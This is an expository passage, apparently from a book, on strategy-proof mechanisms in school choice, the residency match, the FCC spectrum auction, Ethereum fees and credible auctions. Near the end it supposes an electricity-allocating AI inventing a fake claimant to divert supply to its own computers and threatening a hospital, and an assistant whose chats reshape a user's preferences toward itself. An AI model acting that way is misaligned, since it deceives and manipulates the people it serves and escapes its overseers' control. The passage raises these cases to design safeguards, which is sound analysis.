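The economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2017 that some strategy-proof mechanisms are easier to understand than others. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, from the point where honesty and any deviation first differ, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of the deviation.

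In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, who pays the price at which the last rival quit. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ana and the price has reached 8. If she quits now, she gets nothing, which is also the worst that can happen if she stays in and plans to quit at 10. Once the price reaches 10, she can't gain anything by staying in. So at every moment, she can see what to do without thinking about what her rivals might do.

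The sealed second-price auction gives the same result if everyone is honest, but it isn't obviously strategy-proof. If Ana bids 10, her honest bid, she could gain as little as zero, while a bid of 12 could bring her a large gain if all her rivals bid very little. The honest bid would earn her the same gain against those rivals, but to see this she has to compare the two bids case by case, as in the table at the start.

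In Li's experiments, people chose the dominant strategy more often when it was obvious. Letting people choose from the remaining prizes in turn is obviously strategy-proof, while having them submit lists so that a computer can choose for them is strategy-proof but not obviously so. Nearly 30% of the lists in Li's data were dishonest. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed these data and estimate that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport when expecting to choose last as when expecting to choose first.

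The residency match would benefit from an obviously strategy-proof rule, but Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that, in general, no stable rule can be obviously strategy-proof for applicants. A small example shows why. Hospitals X, Y and Z have one place each. X ranks the applicants Ana, Ben, Chloe; Y ranks them Ben, Chloe, Ana; and Z ranks them Chloe, Ana, Ben. Each applicant has one of two possible rankings.

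| Applicant | One possible ranking | The other possible ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X |
| Ben | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y |
| Chloe | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z |

Any stable rule that is strategy-proof for applicants gives the same results as deferred acceptance with applicants making the offers. A designer can still replace the ranked lists with a series of questions, as the ascending auction replaces sealed bids. Someone then has to be the first to reveal their ranking. Suppose Ana goes first and her true ranking is Y, X, Z.

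1. If she is honest, she may get only X. This happens if Chloe's ranking is Y, X, Z and Ben's is Z, Y, X, because Y prefers Chloe to Ana.
2. If she claims to have the other ranking, she may get Y, her favourite. This happens if Ben and Chloe both have the ranking X, Z, Y. Ben takes X, Chloe displaces Ana from Z, and Ana moves to Y.

The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. Honesty would have gotten her Y in the second case too, but she can see that only by working through the cases. The example treats all three applicants alike, so the same problem arises if Ben or Chloe goes first. Allowing more rankings can't remove the problem, because the procedure would still have to work for the rankings in this example.

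If all the hospitals ranked applicants in the same order, the applicants could choose in that order, which would be both stable and obviously strategy-proof. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski showed that a rule can also have both properties for some rankings that differ between hospitals. But with rankings like those in the example, the designer has to give up one of the two. The British experience suggests that giving up stability is risky, so the NRMP depends on applicants understanding its rule or trusting its advice.

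Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the wording of the prompt. If an agent values a painting at 10 under one description and at 7 under another, it has no fixed type to report, and whoever writes the description can influence the auction. Guo proposes obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as a solution. These might help an agent that reasons badly about its rivals, but they can't determine which of the two valuations is right.

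### Competition before the ranking

In 2020, according to official statistics, 46% of new doctors from American medical schools got the program they had ranked first, and 71% got one of their top three. These rates are surprisingly high, because surveys suggest that doctors tend to want the same programs. In *Top of the Batch*, Echenique, González and colleagues (2021) attribute the high rates to what happens before anyone submits a list.

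Suppose 100 doctors all rank 100 hospitals in the same order, each hospital has one place, and the hospitals all rank the doctors in the same order. If the doctors rank every hospital, only one of them gets her first choice, and the 57th-best doctor gets her 57th choice. Now suppose each doctor and hospital can take part in only ten interviews and ranks only those they have met. The ten best doctors interview at the ten best hospitals, the next ten doctors at the next ten hospitals, and so on. Every doctor still gets the same job, but the 57th doctor's hospital is now seventh on her list, and ten doctors get their first-ranked hospital.

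In Echenique and colleagues' simulations, which also allow for differences in taste, about half of the doctors get the first program on their list under most assumptions about preferences. The high success rate is therefore a poor measure of how many doctors get the job they want most. Boston's figure for first choices was misleading for a similar reason, although the doctors in these simulations honestly rank the programs that interviewed them.

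Interviews can also lead to worse assignments. In another of their examples, each doctor and hospital can have only two interviews. One hospital uses both of its interviews on the two strongest doctors, who then take jobs they like better. The third doctor wants that hospital most, but it never interviewed her, so she goes elsewhere and the hospital gets no doctor. The assignment is stable according to the lists, although that doctor and hospital would both prefer to be matched with each other.

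Applicants therefore still have to think strategically about where to apply and interview. In recent years, many specialties have let applicants send a limited number of "signals" to programs that especially interest them. An applicant may waste a signal on a program that was never going to interview her, so she has to guess where it will make a difference, as Boston parents had to guess where their first choice would count.

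Some bargaining also continues after the interviews. In Rees-Jones's survey, 16 students (3%) said a program had offered to rank them higher if they ranked it highly. The NRMP forbids such offers. Only 3 of the 16 said their list was untruthful.

Pay is also outside the match, since applicants can rank jobs but can't use their lists to ask for a higher salary. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match* describes *Jung v. AAMC*, an antitrust suit that a group of residents brought in 2002. They alleged a conspiracy that kept wages low and working hours long, complaints that honest ranking did not address. Congress gave the match an antitrust exemption in 2004.

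Other proposals would change the timing of the match. One plan for obstetrics and gynecology would let programs fill up to half of their places in an early, binding match. Each round could use deferred acceptance and be strategy-proof on its own, but the two together would not be. Suppose Ana prefers North to South, and North offers one place in each round. Ben wins North's early place, so Ana gets South and has to accept it. North then fills its second place with Chloe, though it would have preferred Ana. Ana could have had that place by leaving South off her early list.

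In *Early vs Single Match in the Transition to Residency* (2023), Ashlagi, Love and colleagues simulated this plan with applicants' and programs' real lists. In the simulation using the 2021 lists, 14% of applicants whose first choice was in the specialty did worse than in the single match and 8% did better. Of the 625 who matched early, 188 did worse and only one did better. At the end, 52% of programs had accepted someone they liked less than another applicant who preferred them to her assigned program.

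Many programs would still have a reason to support the plan, because 41% of them got better applicants and only 24% got worse ones. The simulation assumes that everyone submits the same rankings as before, but applicants who understood the plan would probably shorten their early lists. They would then have to guess, as students did in the 1940s, whether to accept a safe job or wait for a better one.

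## The US auction that bought back television spectrum

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the US airwaves, held the "incentive auction" of 2016–17 to move spectrum from television to mobile internet. Its advisers had proved that honest bidding was a dominant strategy, but only for the owner of a single station. Many bidders owned several stations, so they had a reason to sacrifice one sale for the sake of another, unlike a new doctor, who can take only one job.

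The FCC offered stations money to give up their licences, moved the remaining stations onto fewer channels, and sold the cleared spectrum to wireless carriers. It first tried to clear 126 MHz, the width of 21 television channels. Stations wanted $86.4 billion for that much spectrum, but carriers offered $23.1 billion. The FCC lowered the target three times, to 84 MHz. When the auction closed in March 2017, carriers paid $19.6 billion and 175 stations received $10.1 billion. Most of those stations went off the air, and the rest moved to less desirable channels.

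### A price that can only fall

The VCG rule would have made truthful bidding a dominant strategy too, but nobody could compute the payments. Stations near each other can't use the same channel, and sometimes can't use adjacent ones, so any new channel assignment had to satisfy more than a million constraints. Milgrom and Segal (2019), who advised the FCC, explain in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that each VCG payment depends on the difference between two total values for some 2,000 stations. A 1% error in one total would change the payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

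The FCC used a descending clock instead. It offered each station a high price at the start and lowered the offer from round to round. Whenever the FCC cut a station's price, the station could leave the auction for good and stay on the air. Before each cut, software checked that the station would still fit on the remaining channels alongside those that had already left. If the software couldn't find room, the price froze and the station sold its licence at that price.

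The FCC set each station's price by multiplying a base price, which started at 900, by the station's "broadcast volume". This number went up to one million and was higher for stations that reached more people or could interfere with more other stations.

Suppose Ben owns one station, worth 500 to him. As in the ascending auction for a painting, he can see what to do without thinking about the other bidders. While his price is above 500, he should stay, because he can still leave at the next cut. Once it drops below 500, he should leave, because staying can only lead to selling at a loss or leaving later with no gain. The auction is therefore obviously strategy-proof for owners of one station. Ben doesn't need to understand how the FCC chooses the cuts, as long as he knows his price will never rise and he can leave at any cut.

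The proof applies to a slightly simpler auction than the real one. In the real auction, a station could also take less money and move to a lower-quality band, as *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2023) points out. With that third option, even an owner with only one station had no obviously dominant strategy.

### An owner with two stations

Milgrom and Segal's proof assumes that bidders are "single-minded", which here means that each owns one station and decides only whether to sell it. An example from *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, by Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), shows why this assumption matters. Ana owns two stations, worth 100 and 300 to her, and Ben owns one worth 500 to him. Only one channel is left, so the FCC has to buy two of the three stations. The opening price for each station is 900.

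If everyone is honest, Ben leaves at 500 and takes the channel. Ana's prices freeze, and she sells both stations for 500 each. If she instead withdraws the station worth 300 at the start, that station takes the channel, and the prices for her other station and Ben's freeze at 900.

| | Ana bids honestly | Ana withholds one station |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each station sold | 500 | 900 |
| Ana's profit | 600 | 800 |
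| Ben's profit | 0 | 400 |
| Total the FCC pays | 1,000 | 1,800 |

Ana gives up a profit of 200 on the station she withholds and earns 400 more on the other. The FCC still gets two stations but pays 80% more for them. It also takes Ben's station off the air instead of the one Ana withheld, which is worth 200 less.

If Ana's two stations had different owners, neither owner would do this, because the one who left would lose 200 so that the other could gain 400. Milgrom and Segal prove that no group of single-station owners can bid dishonestly and all end up better off, since the first to depart from honesty can't gain by it. But Ana owns both stations, so she benefits whenever their total rises, even if one of them loses.

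Milgrom and Segal knew that some owners had several stations. They recommended the clock anyway because they thought the auction's success depended on attracting hundreds of small broadcasters, most of whom would sell no more than one station in a market and wouldn't hire expensive advisers. They add that market power became a bigger concern after the design was largely complete, as investors bought several stations in the same markets.

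### Estimating the cost

Doraszelski and colleagues estimated how much this withholding might have added to the FCC's bill. They estimated what each of 1,670 stations was worth, using its likely cash flow or, if higher, the value of its licence and tower alone. They simulated the auction with 100 sets of values drawn from these estimates, comparing a version in which every station bid honestly with one in which companies that owned several stations in the same local market could withhold some of them at the opening price. They searched for every equilibrium in each of 202 markets, which took over five million simulated auctions for each target.

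| Target | Payouts with honest bidding | Average payouts with withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 MHz | $2.48 billion | $2.81 billion | 13.5% |
| 126 MHz | $15.77 billion | $22.46 billion | 42.4% |

Withholding raises the FCC's costs more at the higher target because the FCC has to buy more stations, including some that are much more valuable. Removing one cheap station from the auction can then raise prices sharply. In one simulation for Philadelphia, the investment firm NRJ owned one station worth $15.3 million and another worth $230,000. By withholding the cheaper station, NRJ gave up a $40.6 million profit on it but gained $51.8 million on the other. The FCC's bill for the city rose by $539 million, most of which went to other owners.

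Owners of single stations therefore benefited almost as much as owners who withheld stations. At the 84 MHz target, 498 stations shared an owner with another station in their market, but withholding only about 29 of them was enough to produce the average price increase.

Most of the harm fell on taxpayers, since roughly the same stations sold in both versions. Doraszelski and colleagues doubt that withholding also reduced the amount of spectrum cleared. At the previous target of 108 MHz, stations wanted $40.3 billion and carriers offered $19.7 billion. Even if withholding had inflated the stations' figure by 42.4%, honest bidding would have lowered it only to $28.3 billion, still above the carriers' offer.

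The simulation predicts payouts of $2.8 billion at the final target, far below the $10.1 billion the FCC paid. One reason is that it assumes every eligible station took part, but only 54% of the 1,670 did. With the actual participants, the prediction rises to $4.8 billion. Withholding then raises payouts by $423 million instead of $334 million, but the percentage increase falls from 13.5% to 9.8%.

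The simulation also ignores owners who withhold a station in one market to raise prices in another. When the researchers let NRJ do this with a single station near Harrisburg, payouts in Philadelphia rose by 6.3%. They conclude that their main results probably understate the effect, which seems likely in dollars. Applying 13.5% to the real payouts would put the cost of withholding at about $1.2 billion, but that would be little more than a guess.

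### What owners actually did

Between 2011 and 2015, three private equity firms bought 48 stations for about $380 million. Newspapers reported that the firms planned to resell them to the FCC. They sold only 19 (40%) in the auction, for about $1.1 billion, and resold another 26 (54%) soon afterwards. Together, the firms made $938 million on the stations they sold to the FCC and lost $25 million on those they resold. This is what we'd expect if they had bought some stations mainly to keep them out of the auction, though falling prices or a poor choice of stations could also explain the losses.

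The FCC later released the bids, which are harder to explain innocently. Aperjis, Ausubel and Baranov (2019) analysed them in a conference draft, *Supply Reduction in the Broadcast Incentive Auction*. One of the three firms, OTA, had bought 11 stations in the Pittsburgh area for $8.6 million. It sold five to the FCC for $73.9 million and withdrew the other six at prices totalling $273 million. An honest bidder withdraws a station when the price falls to the station's value to that bidder, so these bids imply that the six were worth about $273 million to OTA. Within months it had resold five for a total of $275,000 and apparently let the sixth licence lapse. OTA may have hurried the sale for tax reasons, but Aperjis, Ausubel and Baranov calculate that, even allowing for this, the stations were hardly worth more than one or two million dollars.

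The pattern extended beyond investors. Central Michigan University entered five stations and tried to withdraw four in the first round. Of the 24 stations that dropped out in that round, 17 (71%) could interfere with another station entered by the same company, compared with 39% of all the stations in the analysis. Aperjis and colleagues don't estimate what withholding cost the FCC, but they give good evidence that the behaviour Doraszelski and colleagues simulated really happened.

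### Two possible repairs

Doraszelski and colleagues propose that an owner who withdraws one station should also have to withdraw all their stations with a higher broadcast volume. In the Philadelphia simulation, NRJ withheld the station with the lower volume to get a better price for the other. Under this rule it would have had to withdraw both, which would have left it with nothing to sell.

In the simulations, this rule reduces the extra payouts by 71% at the 84 MHz target and by 89% at 126 MHz. Some remain because an owner can still withhold a high-volume station and sell a low-volume one, so honesty is still not a dominant strategy for these owners. But the rule is simple and uses figures the FCC had already published. The researchers leave open whether the FCC could legally have imposed it.

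Aperjis and colleagues consider a VCG rule that treats each owner, rather than each station, as a bidder. This makes honesty a dominant strategy again, but it doesn't necessarily save the FCC money. Suppose two channels are left in the earlier example, so the FCC has to buy only one station. In the clock auction, an honest Ana sells her cheaper station for 300, the price at which her other station leaves. If she withdraws the other station at the start, she gets 500, because the price stops falling when Ben leaves. The VCG rule pays an honest Ana the same 500, since without her the FCC would have to buy Ben's station.

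In other examples in the same draft, the VCG rule is cheaper and more efficient than the clock auction, but it is still slow to compute. In simulations that Milgrom and Segal report, the VCG result for just 202 stations took more than 90 days of computing time on average, compared with an hour and a half for the clock auction.

### Moves made before the auction

Both repairs depend on the FCC knowing who owns each station. Some companies entered the auction under several names and registration numbers. Using registration numbers alone, Aperjis and colleagues found 251 stations that could interfere with another station of the same owner. After they used public filings to identify which names belonged to the same company, they found 366. A rule that relied on registration numbers would have missed almost a third of these stations.

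The FCC already limited how many stations a company could own in one market, but it had written those limits to protect competition in advertising. The limits didn't apply to low-power stations, which made up 33 of the 48 that the private equity firms bought. If the FCC had closed that gap, investors could have bought stations in neighbouring markets instead, as NRJ did near Harrisburg. Investors also had plenty of time to adapt. Congress authorised the auction in 2012, the FCC announced its format in 2014, and bidding began in 2016.

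The FCC could have ignored any change of ownership after a certain date, but that would have solved only a small part of the problem. The private equity firms held 48 of the 1,368 stations whose owners had more than one. Most of the others had belonged to the same owners for years, for reasons unrelated to the auction. The assumption behind the proof was therefore already wrong for many bidders, and the new purchases made it less accurate.

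None of this contradicts the theorem, because a participant with one station could still do no better than bid honestly. But a game form starts with a list of participants and the messages open to each. Buying a station changes that list, and the theorem doesn't restrict what people do before the list is fixed. The uniform rule had the same limit. It gave each power site a reason to report its need honestly, but not to register as one site instead of two, so a site gained by splitting itself up, whereas station owners gained by combining stations.

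Designers can sometimes extend the guarantee to earlier moves by including them in the model. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment*, Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues (2023) study truthful mechanisms that use fast approximate calculations, as large auctions often must. Some of these mechanisms guarantee nearly 100% of the best possible result when bidders' values are fixed, but nothing once bidders can invest beforehand to change those values. For one standard problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space, they found fast methods with guarantees close to 100% in both cases.

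This enlarges the game form but will still leave out some moves. A designer who allows for investment may overlook mergers, or may allow for both and overlook a private agreement between two owners. Patches are most useful when the moves they leave open are expensive or easy to detect. The limit on withdrawals seems worth having for that reason, even though it can't restore the original guarantee.

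The auction also guaranteed a channel to every station that left it, whoever owned the station and whatever the other bidders were trying to do. The FCC cut a station's price only after its software had found room for that station, and if the software ran out of time, the FCC assumed there was no room. This guarantee holds for every message, like the one the households' circuit breakers provide.

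Suppose the electricity AI used a descending clock to pay households to switch off during a shortage. Honesty would be a dominant strategy for a household that bid for itself. But if 400 households let the same app bid for them, and its developer took a share of the payments, the developer could profit by keeping a few of them out of the auction. The AI would then pay more than its engineers had expected. It could still keep the load below 3,000 kilowatts if it never released a household it needed, and if enough households accepted the opening price and then switched off.

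## Ethereum's transaction fees

The theorems about Boston's schools, the doctors' match and the spectrum auction all assume that whoever runs the mechanism follows its rules. Blockchain designers can't assume this, because they rely on strangers who want to make money to run part of the mechanism.

A blockchain is a public record of payments and other transactions that many independent computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds transactions in batches called blocks. Space in a block is limited, so users attach a bid to each transaction. The block's producer (a miner, in older papers) sees the bids and chooses which transactions to include. The blockchain's software then determines which of these to carry out, what each user pays and how much the producer receives. The producer can't alter these calculations, but can leave out real bids and add fake ones under invented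 names.

Like Bitcoin, Ethereum originally used a first-price auction, so users had to guess what others would bid. A second-price auction would seem to solve that problem.

Suppose a block has room for one transaction, and Ana and Ben bid their true values of 10 and 4. The block also lists Ben's losing bid because the software uses it to set the price, so Ana should pay 4. But the producer can list a fake bid of 9 instead. Ana still wins but pays 9, and the producer pays nothing for the fake bid because it loses.

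A ban on fake bids wouldn't be enough. The producer could ask Ben to raise his own bid to 9 in return for 2 of the extra 5 that Ana would then pay. Chung and Shi (2021) point out in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that blockchains make such deals easy, because software can automatically enforce a contract between the two.

### Three requirements

In 2020 the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden set out three properties that a fee rule should have:

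- User truthfulness: bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy for users, as long as the producer follows the rule.
- Producer honesty: whatever users bid, the producer can't earn more by adding fake bids or departing from the rule about what to include.
- Resistance to side deals: the producer and users can't increase their combined gain by dealing outside the protocol.

Researchers disagree about how much resistance to side deals to require. Chung and Shi's strict version requires that the producer can't gain by teaming up with even one user. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) uses Roughgarden's weaker version, which considers only deals among the producer and all the users together. The deal with Ben violates the strict version but not the weaker one, because the extra 5 comes from Ana and the total gain stays the same.

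### The fee that Ethereum destroys

Ethereum has used a fee rule called EIP-1559 since 2021. Users must pay a base fee for every transaction and can add a tip for the block's producer. The software destroys, or "burns", the base fee. According to Ethereum's *EIP 1559 FAQ*, the base fee changes from block to block to keep average use near a target, and a single block can hold up to twice the target.

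Suppose the base fee is 3 and the block has room for everyone willing to pay it. Ana and Ben pay 3 each, plus a negligible tip. Chloe, whose transaction is worth only 2 to her, stays out. Ana can't lower the fee by bidding less. A fake transaction would cost the producer 3 and wouldn't raise what anyone else pays. Side deals don't help either, because including Chloe's transaction would burn 3 to gain 2, and leaving out Ben's would give up a net gain of 1. The rule therefore has all three properties.

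It would not if the producer kept the base fee. The producer could then include Chloe's transaction and privately return 2 of the 3 she paid, which would leave each of them 1 better off.

The base fee can be too low when demand suddenly rises. If only one transaction fits and the base fee is still 3, the producer picks the one with the higher tip. Ben would tip at most 1, so Ana should tip slightly more than 1, but she can only work this out if she knows Ben's value. The rule then works as a first-price auction again and no longer satisfies user truthfulness. Chung and colleagues report that 5,840 of the 256,595 blocks Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024, about 2.3%, were full.

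Roughgarden also considered a version without tips. Users then don't have to guess, but when the block is full, Ana can privately pay the producer to choose her transaction over Ben's. The table shows which properties each rule has when the block is full, and it uses the weaker version of resistance to side deals.

| Rule | User truthfulness | Producer honesty | Resistance to side deals |
|---|---|---|---|
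| First-price auction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price auction | Yes | No | Yes |
| EIP-1559 | No | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-1559 without tips | Yes | Yes | No |

### Why no rule works when blocks are full

Chung and Shi proved that if a rule satisfies both user truthfulness and the strict version of resistance to side deals, the block producer earns nothing from fees, even when the block has room for every transaction. The argument for rules that don't use chance is as follows.

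1. Under a truthful rule, a winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If Ana changes her bid without changing whether she wins, her own gain stays the same. The producer's revenue must stay the same too, or the producer would pay her to submit whichever of these bids brought in the most.
2. Revenue also can't jump at the bid where Ana starts to win. If her value is very close to that bid, she hardly cares whether she wins, so she would bid on the more profitable side in return for a small part of the jump.
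3. Ana's bid therefore never affects the producer's revenue, and neither does anyone else's. Lower all the bids to zero, one at a time. Revenue doesn't change along the way, and at the end nobody pays anything, so it was zero from the start.

Limited block space then rules out every useful rule. Suppose a rule carries out a transaction with a bid of 5 in some block. Add so many users with values of 6 that they can't all fit, so at least one of them, Chloe, misses out. The producer can ignore the other newcomers and replace the user who bid 5 with Chloe, at the same bid. She pays at most 5 for something worth 6 to her, and the producer loses nothing, because its revenue is always zero. Only a rule that never carries out any transactions prevents this.

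Chung and colleagues showed that when block space is limited, no fee rule can combine user truthfulness and producer honesty with even the weaker version of resistance to side deals. The proof is short for rules that don't use chance.

1. The highest bids must win. If Ben's transaction, worth 4, went through and Ana's, worth 10, didn't, they could swap bids and the group would gain 6.
2. The amount burned can depend only on the number of winners. Otherwise the group could sometimes submit a different block with the same number of winners and burn less.
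3. Let m be the largest number of winners the rule ever allows. If more than m users have very high values, the rule must accept m of them, because the group would gain from any it left out. User truthfulness then requires each winner to pay the highest losing bid.
4. The producer can add a fake bid slightly above that losing bid. Every winner pays more, the amount burned stays the same, and the producer keeps the difference.

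So the manipulation that defeats the second-price auction works against any such rule. A longer proof covers rules that use chance. The theorem applies to rules under which users are asked to bid their true values. Chung and colleagues constructed a rule outside that class with all three properties, but they describe it as contrived. It works only because their definition lets the group aim for a way of bidding other than the one that is best for each user.

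These results also leave out what producers can earn from a block's contents, for example by placing their own trade just ahead of a user's. Roughgarden reports that when producers can profit this way, no non-trivial rule has both user truthfulness and producer honesty.

### Ways round the theorems

One option is to take the choice of transactions away from any single producer. In *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?*, Shi, Chung and Wu (2022) have a committee of producers run the rule together using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that stops any member from dropping bids or changing the result. Some useful rules for full blocks then satisfy user truthfulness and producer honesty, and also withstand deals with a single user. But the producers still earn nothing, and if two or more users can join a deal, the only rules that withstand it leave everyone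 with an expected gain of zero.

Designers could also tolerate small gains from cheating. If they accept gains of up to 0.10 from deals with at most five users, and the block has room for everyone, the producer can charge each user a fixed price of 0.02 and keep it. But when the block is full, Shi and colleagues find a ceiling on the total benefit to users and producers. This ceiling depends on the size of the block and the tolerance, but doesn't rise when the transactions are worth more.

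Chung and Shi's "burning second-price auction" relies on cheating having a later cost. In Bitcoin, users can't withdraw a transaction once they have posted it, so a fake bid that loses in one block may win in a later one, and whoever posted it would have to pay. If a block lists bids of 10, 8 and 4, the top two win and pay 4 each, but the producer gets only 4 of that 8 and the software burns the rest. By replacing the lowest bid with a fake 7, the producer would earn 3 more now but might have to pay 7 later. When the expected cost of cheating is lower, the auction has to accept fewer transactions to keep everyone honest.

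Other solutions need assumptions about beliefs. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) considers a producer who publicly threatens to exclude anyone who doesn't privately pay an extra $5. With a base fee of $3, Ana would pay $8 for a transaction worth $10 to her, and Ben would give up. EIP-1559 doesn't prevent this even when blocks have plenty of room, because the definition of producer honesty above treats users' bids as fixed.

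Ganesh and colleagues identify the rules that give producers no reason to make such threats while keeping users truthful and producers honest. Without encryption or chance, the only such rules charge a fixed price, burn a carefully chosen part of it and require enough block space for everyone. Choosing the right amounts requires knowing what the producer believes about users' values, the sort of knowledge Wilson advised designers not to rely on. An encrypted second-price auction avoids this requirement because the producer must choose any fake bids and a minimum price before anyone can read the real bids. But it doesn't resist side deals between parties who know each other's values, and the same researchers had already proved that no rule, encrypted or not, can remove the incentive for threats and also have all three of the original properties.

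Beliefs also matter in newer designs where several producers propose transactions at the same time. In *Bayesian analysis of inclusion transaction fee mechanisms with multiple concurrent proposers*, Milionis and Babel (2026) prove that charging users for every copy of a transaction that producers include leads to efficient results in Bayesian equilibria as the number of users grows. This is much weaker than a dominant-strategy guarantee.

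Colluders can also have trouble trusting one another, so Mathues V.X. (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, counts a side deal as a threat only if its members have a reason to tell each other their true values. With a single bidder, a truthful rule resists such deals exactly when it posts a fixed price that isn't too high.

*Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (Zhang, Park and Wu, 2026) requires that nobody can harm an honest participant without also making themselves worse off. This requirement, called rational-harm proofness, may be the most useful recent advance for AI safety. User truthfulness requires only that a user can't gain by lying, so it still allows lies that harm others. In the second-price auction, for example, Ben is going to lose anyway, so he can raise his bid from 4 to 9 and make Ana pay 5 more at no cost to himself.

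When a single producer chooses the transactions, no rule can combine all four of these properties: this protection against deals between the producer and a user, user truthfulness, producer honesty, and positive revenue for the producer. Any three are possible. Zhang and colleagues construct a rule, run by a committee through multi-party computation, that has all four and also prevents costless harm by users or producers acting alone. The rule has to use chance, because a truthful rule that prevented costless harm by users without using chance would carry out no transactions whenever there were more users than space. A producer and a user may still profit from a deal under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but not by making an honest participant worse off.

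### Cheating that nobody can detect

Everyone can inspect an Ethereum block after the fact, but bidders in most auctions see much less. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and can cheat as long as what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. For example, a winner who bids $100 in a second-price auction and has to pay $99 can't tell whether somebody else really bid $99. The paper quotes an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

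"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" calls an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following its rules. The paper considers auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders whose values are independent and come from the same distribution. No such auction can have all three of the properties of being credible, strategy-proof and static (each bidder submits one sealed bid), but each of the standard auctions has two. A first-price auction is static and credible, because winners pay their own bids and so know what they owe. A second-price auction is static and strategy-proof, and an ascending auction is strategy-proof and credible.

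To see why an ascending auction is credible, suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and Ben quits when the price reaches 6. The auctioneer could pretend he is still bidding and raise the price to 7. But she knows only that Ana's value lies between 6 and 10, so there is a 25% chance that Ana quits too. The auctioneer's average revenue would fall from 6 to 5.25.

If Ben had quit at 2, the auctioneer could have raised her average revenue from 2 to about 3.1 by pretending he was still bidding until the price reached 5. The auction is therefore credible only if it starts at a minimum price of 5. The auctioneer's reason to be honest, unlike Ana's, depends on beliefs, because the right minimum price depends on how likely she thinks each value is.

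The revelation principle is misleading here because an auctioneer who learns the most each bidder would pay also learns how much she can overcharge them. The ascending auction avoids this problem because Ana never has to reveal how much more she would have paid.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the problem is worse when the seller has private information about her own costs. Even the best first-price auction is then no longer credible, although an ascending auction still can be.

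### When an AI runs the rule

An AI that runs a mechanism has the same opportunities to cheat as a block producer or an auctioneer. Suppose the electricity AI uses the uniform rule to divide 100 units among three sites that claim 30, 40 and 50. The cap should be 35, which gives the hospital its full 30. The AI invents a fourth site that claims 25. The cap falls to 25, each real site gets 25, and the AI has 25 units to use for its own computers or to trade to a site for something in return. No site can detect this from its own share, because a real fourth site would have had the same effect. Honest reporting is still a dominant strategy for every site, so the proof of strategy-proofness is still correct.

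That proof is about the rule the AI announced, so in the specification o(π, b) ∈ S, the policy π has to be what the AI actually does, including the claims it enters, what it tells each site and any private payments or promises it makes. The engineers could require every allocation to match the uniform rule applied to the claims of real sites. They would also need to forbid the AI from making anyone's supply depend on anything else, or it could threaten the hospital the way the producer in Ganesh and colleagues' paper threatens users.

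Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, study similar problems in markets where personal AI agents buy computing services. They extend Akbarpour and Li's result to sellers whose services share limited capacity. In their computed examples, fake bids raise the operator's revenue by 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market creates. The extra revenue comes from the buyers, and the total value stays the same.

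Lovén and colleagues suggest making bids public, or having bidders commit to them before anyone reveals them, so that participants can check the result. Another solution is to have someone who gets no share of the revenue run the market, but this fails if the operator owns even a small stake in a business that does. It would be particularly hard to establish that an AI operator has no such interest, since its developers may not know what it stands to gain from an allocation.

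Engineers could instead give the AI less to decide. Ordinary software could calculate each site's share from a list of claims, much as Ethereum's software calculates payments. But Ethereum's producers can cause every problem described above just by controlling what goes into a block, so somebody other than the AI would have to keep the list and check that each site on it exists. If the list were published, the sites could check the result, but if the AI served households, people could also see which of their neighbours had a dialysis machine.

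## When the rule, or the AI, changes what people want

Even if an AI follows its announced rule exactly and anyone can check that it does, its guarantee depends on the assumption, shared by every theorem so far, that people's types are fixed before the mechanism runs. If the mechanism changes what people want, they can report their preferences truthfully every time and still end up with something they would once have refused.

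In a direct mechanism, honesty is a dominant strategy if, for every false report θᵢ′ and all reports m₋ᵢ by the others,

uᵢ(g(θᵢ, m₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(θᵢ′, m₋ᵢ), θᵢ).

The last θᵢ on each side represents the preferences used to judge the result. These are the same on both sides and don't depend on the rule g or on anyone's report. If the rule runs every month, a designer can check the inequality for each month using the preferences people have that month. The inequality can hold every month even if each month's outcome determines the next month's preferences.

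### Two months with an AI assistant

Suppose an AI assistant plans Ana's Friday evenings. At the start of each month, it asks whether she would rather have dinner with friends or talk to it on those evenings, and it arranges whichever she chooses. It also chats with her for five minutes a day, regardless of her choice. In the first month Ana prefers her friends, but by the second month the chats have made her prefer the assistant.

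| A month of Fridays | Value by Ana's first preferences | Value by her last preferences |
|---|---|---|
| With friends | 10 | 4 |
| With the assistant | 2 | 12 |

Ana truthfully asks for her friends in the first month and the assistant in the second, and gets both. Honesty is a dominant strategy each time, because her answer affects only that month's Fridays. By her first preferences, the two months are worth 10 + 2 = 12. Without the chats, she would have seen her friends in both months, which would have been worth 20. By her last preferences, the two months are worth 4 + 12 = 16, compared with 8 without the chats. The chats left her 8 worse off or 8 better off, depending on which preferences we use, and strategy-proofness doesn't help us choose.

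Even if Ana sees the change coming, she can't prevent it by lying, because no answer in the message space stops the chats.

### A fine for late parents

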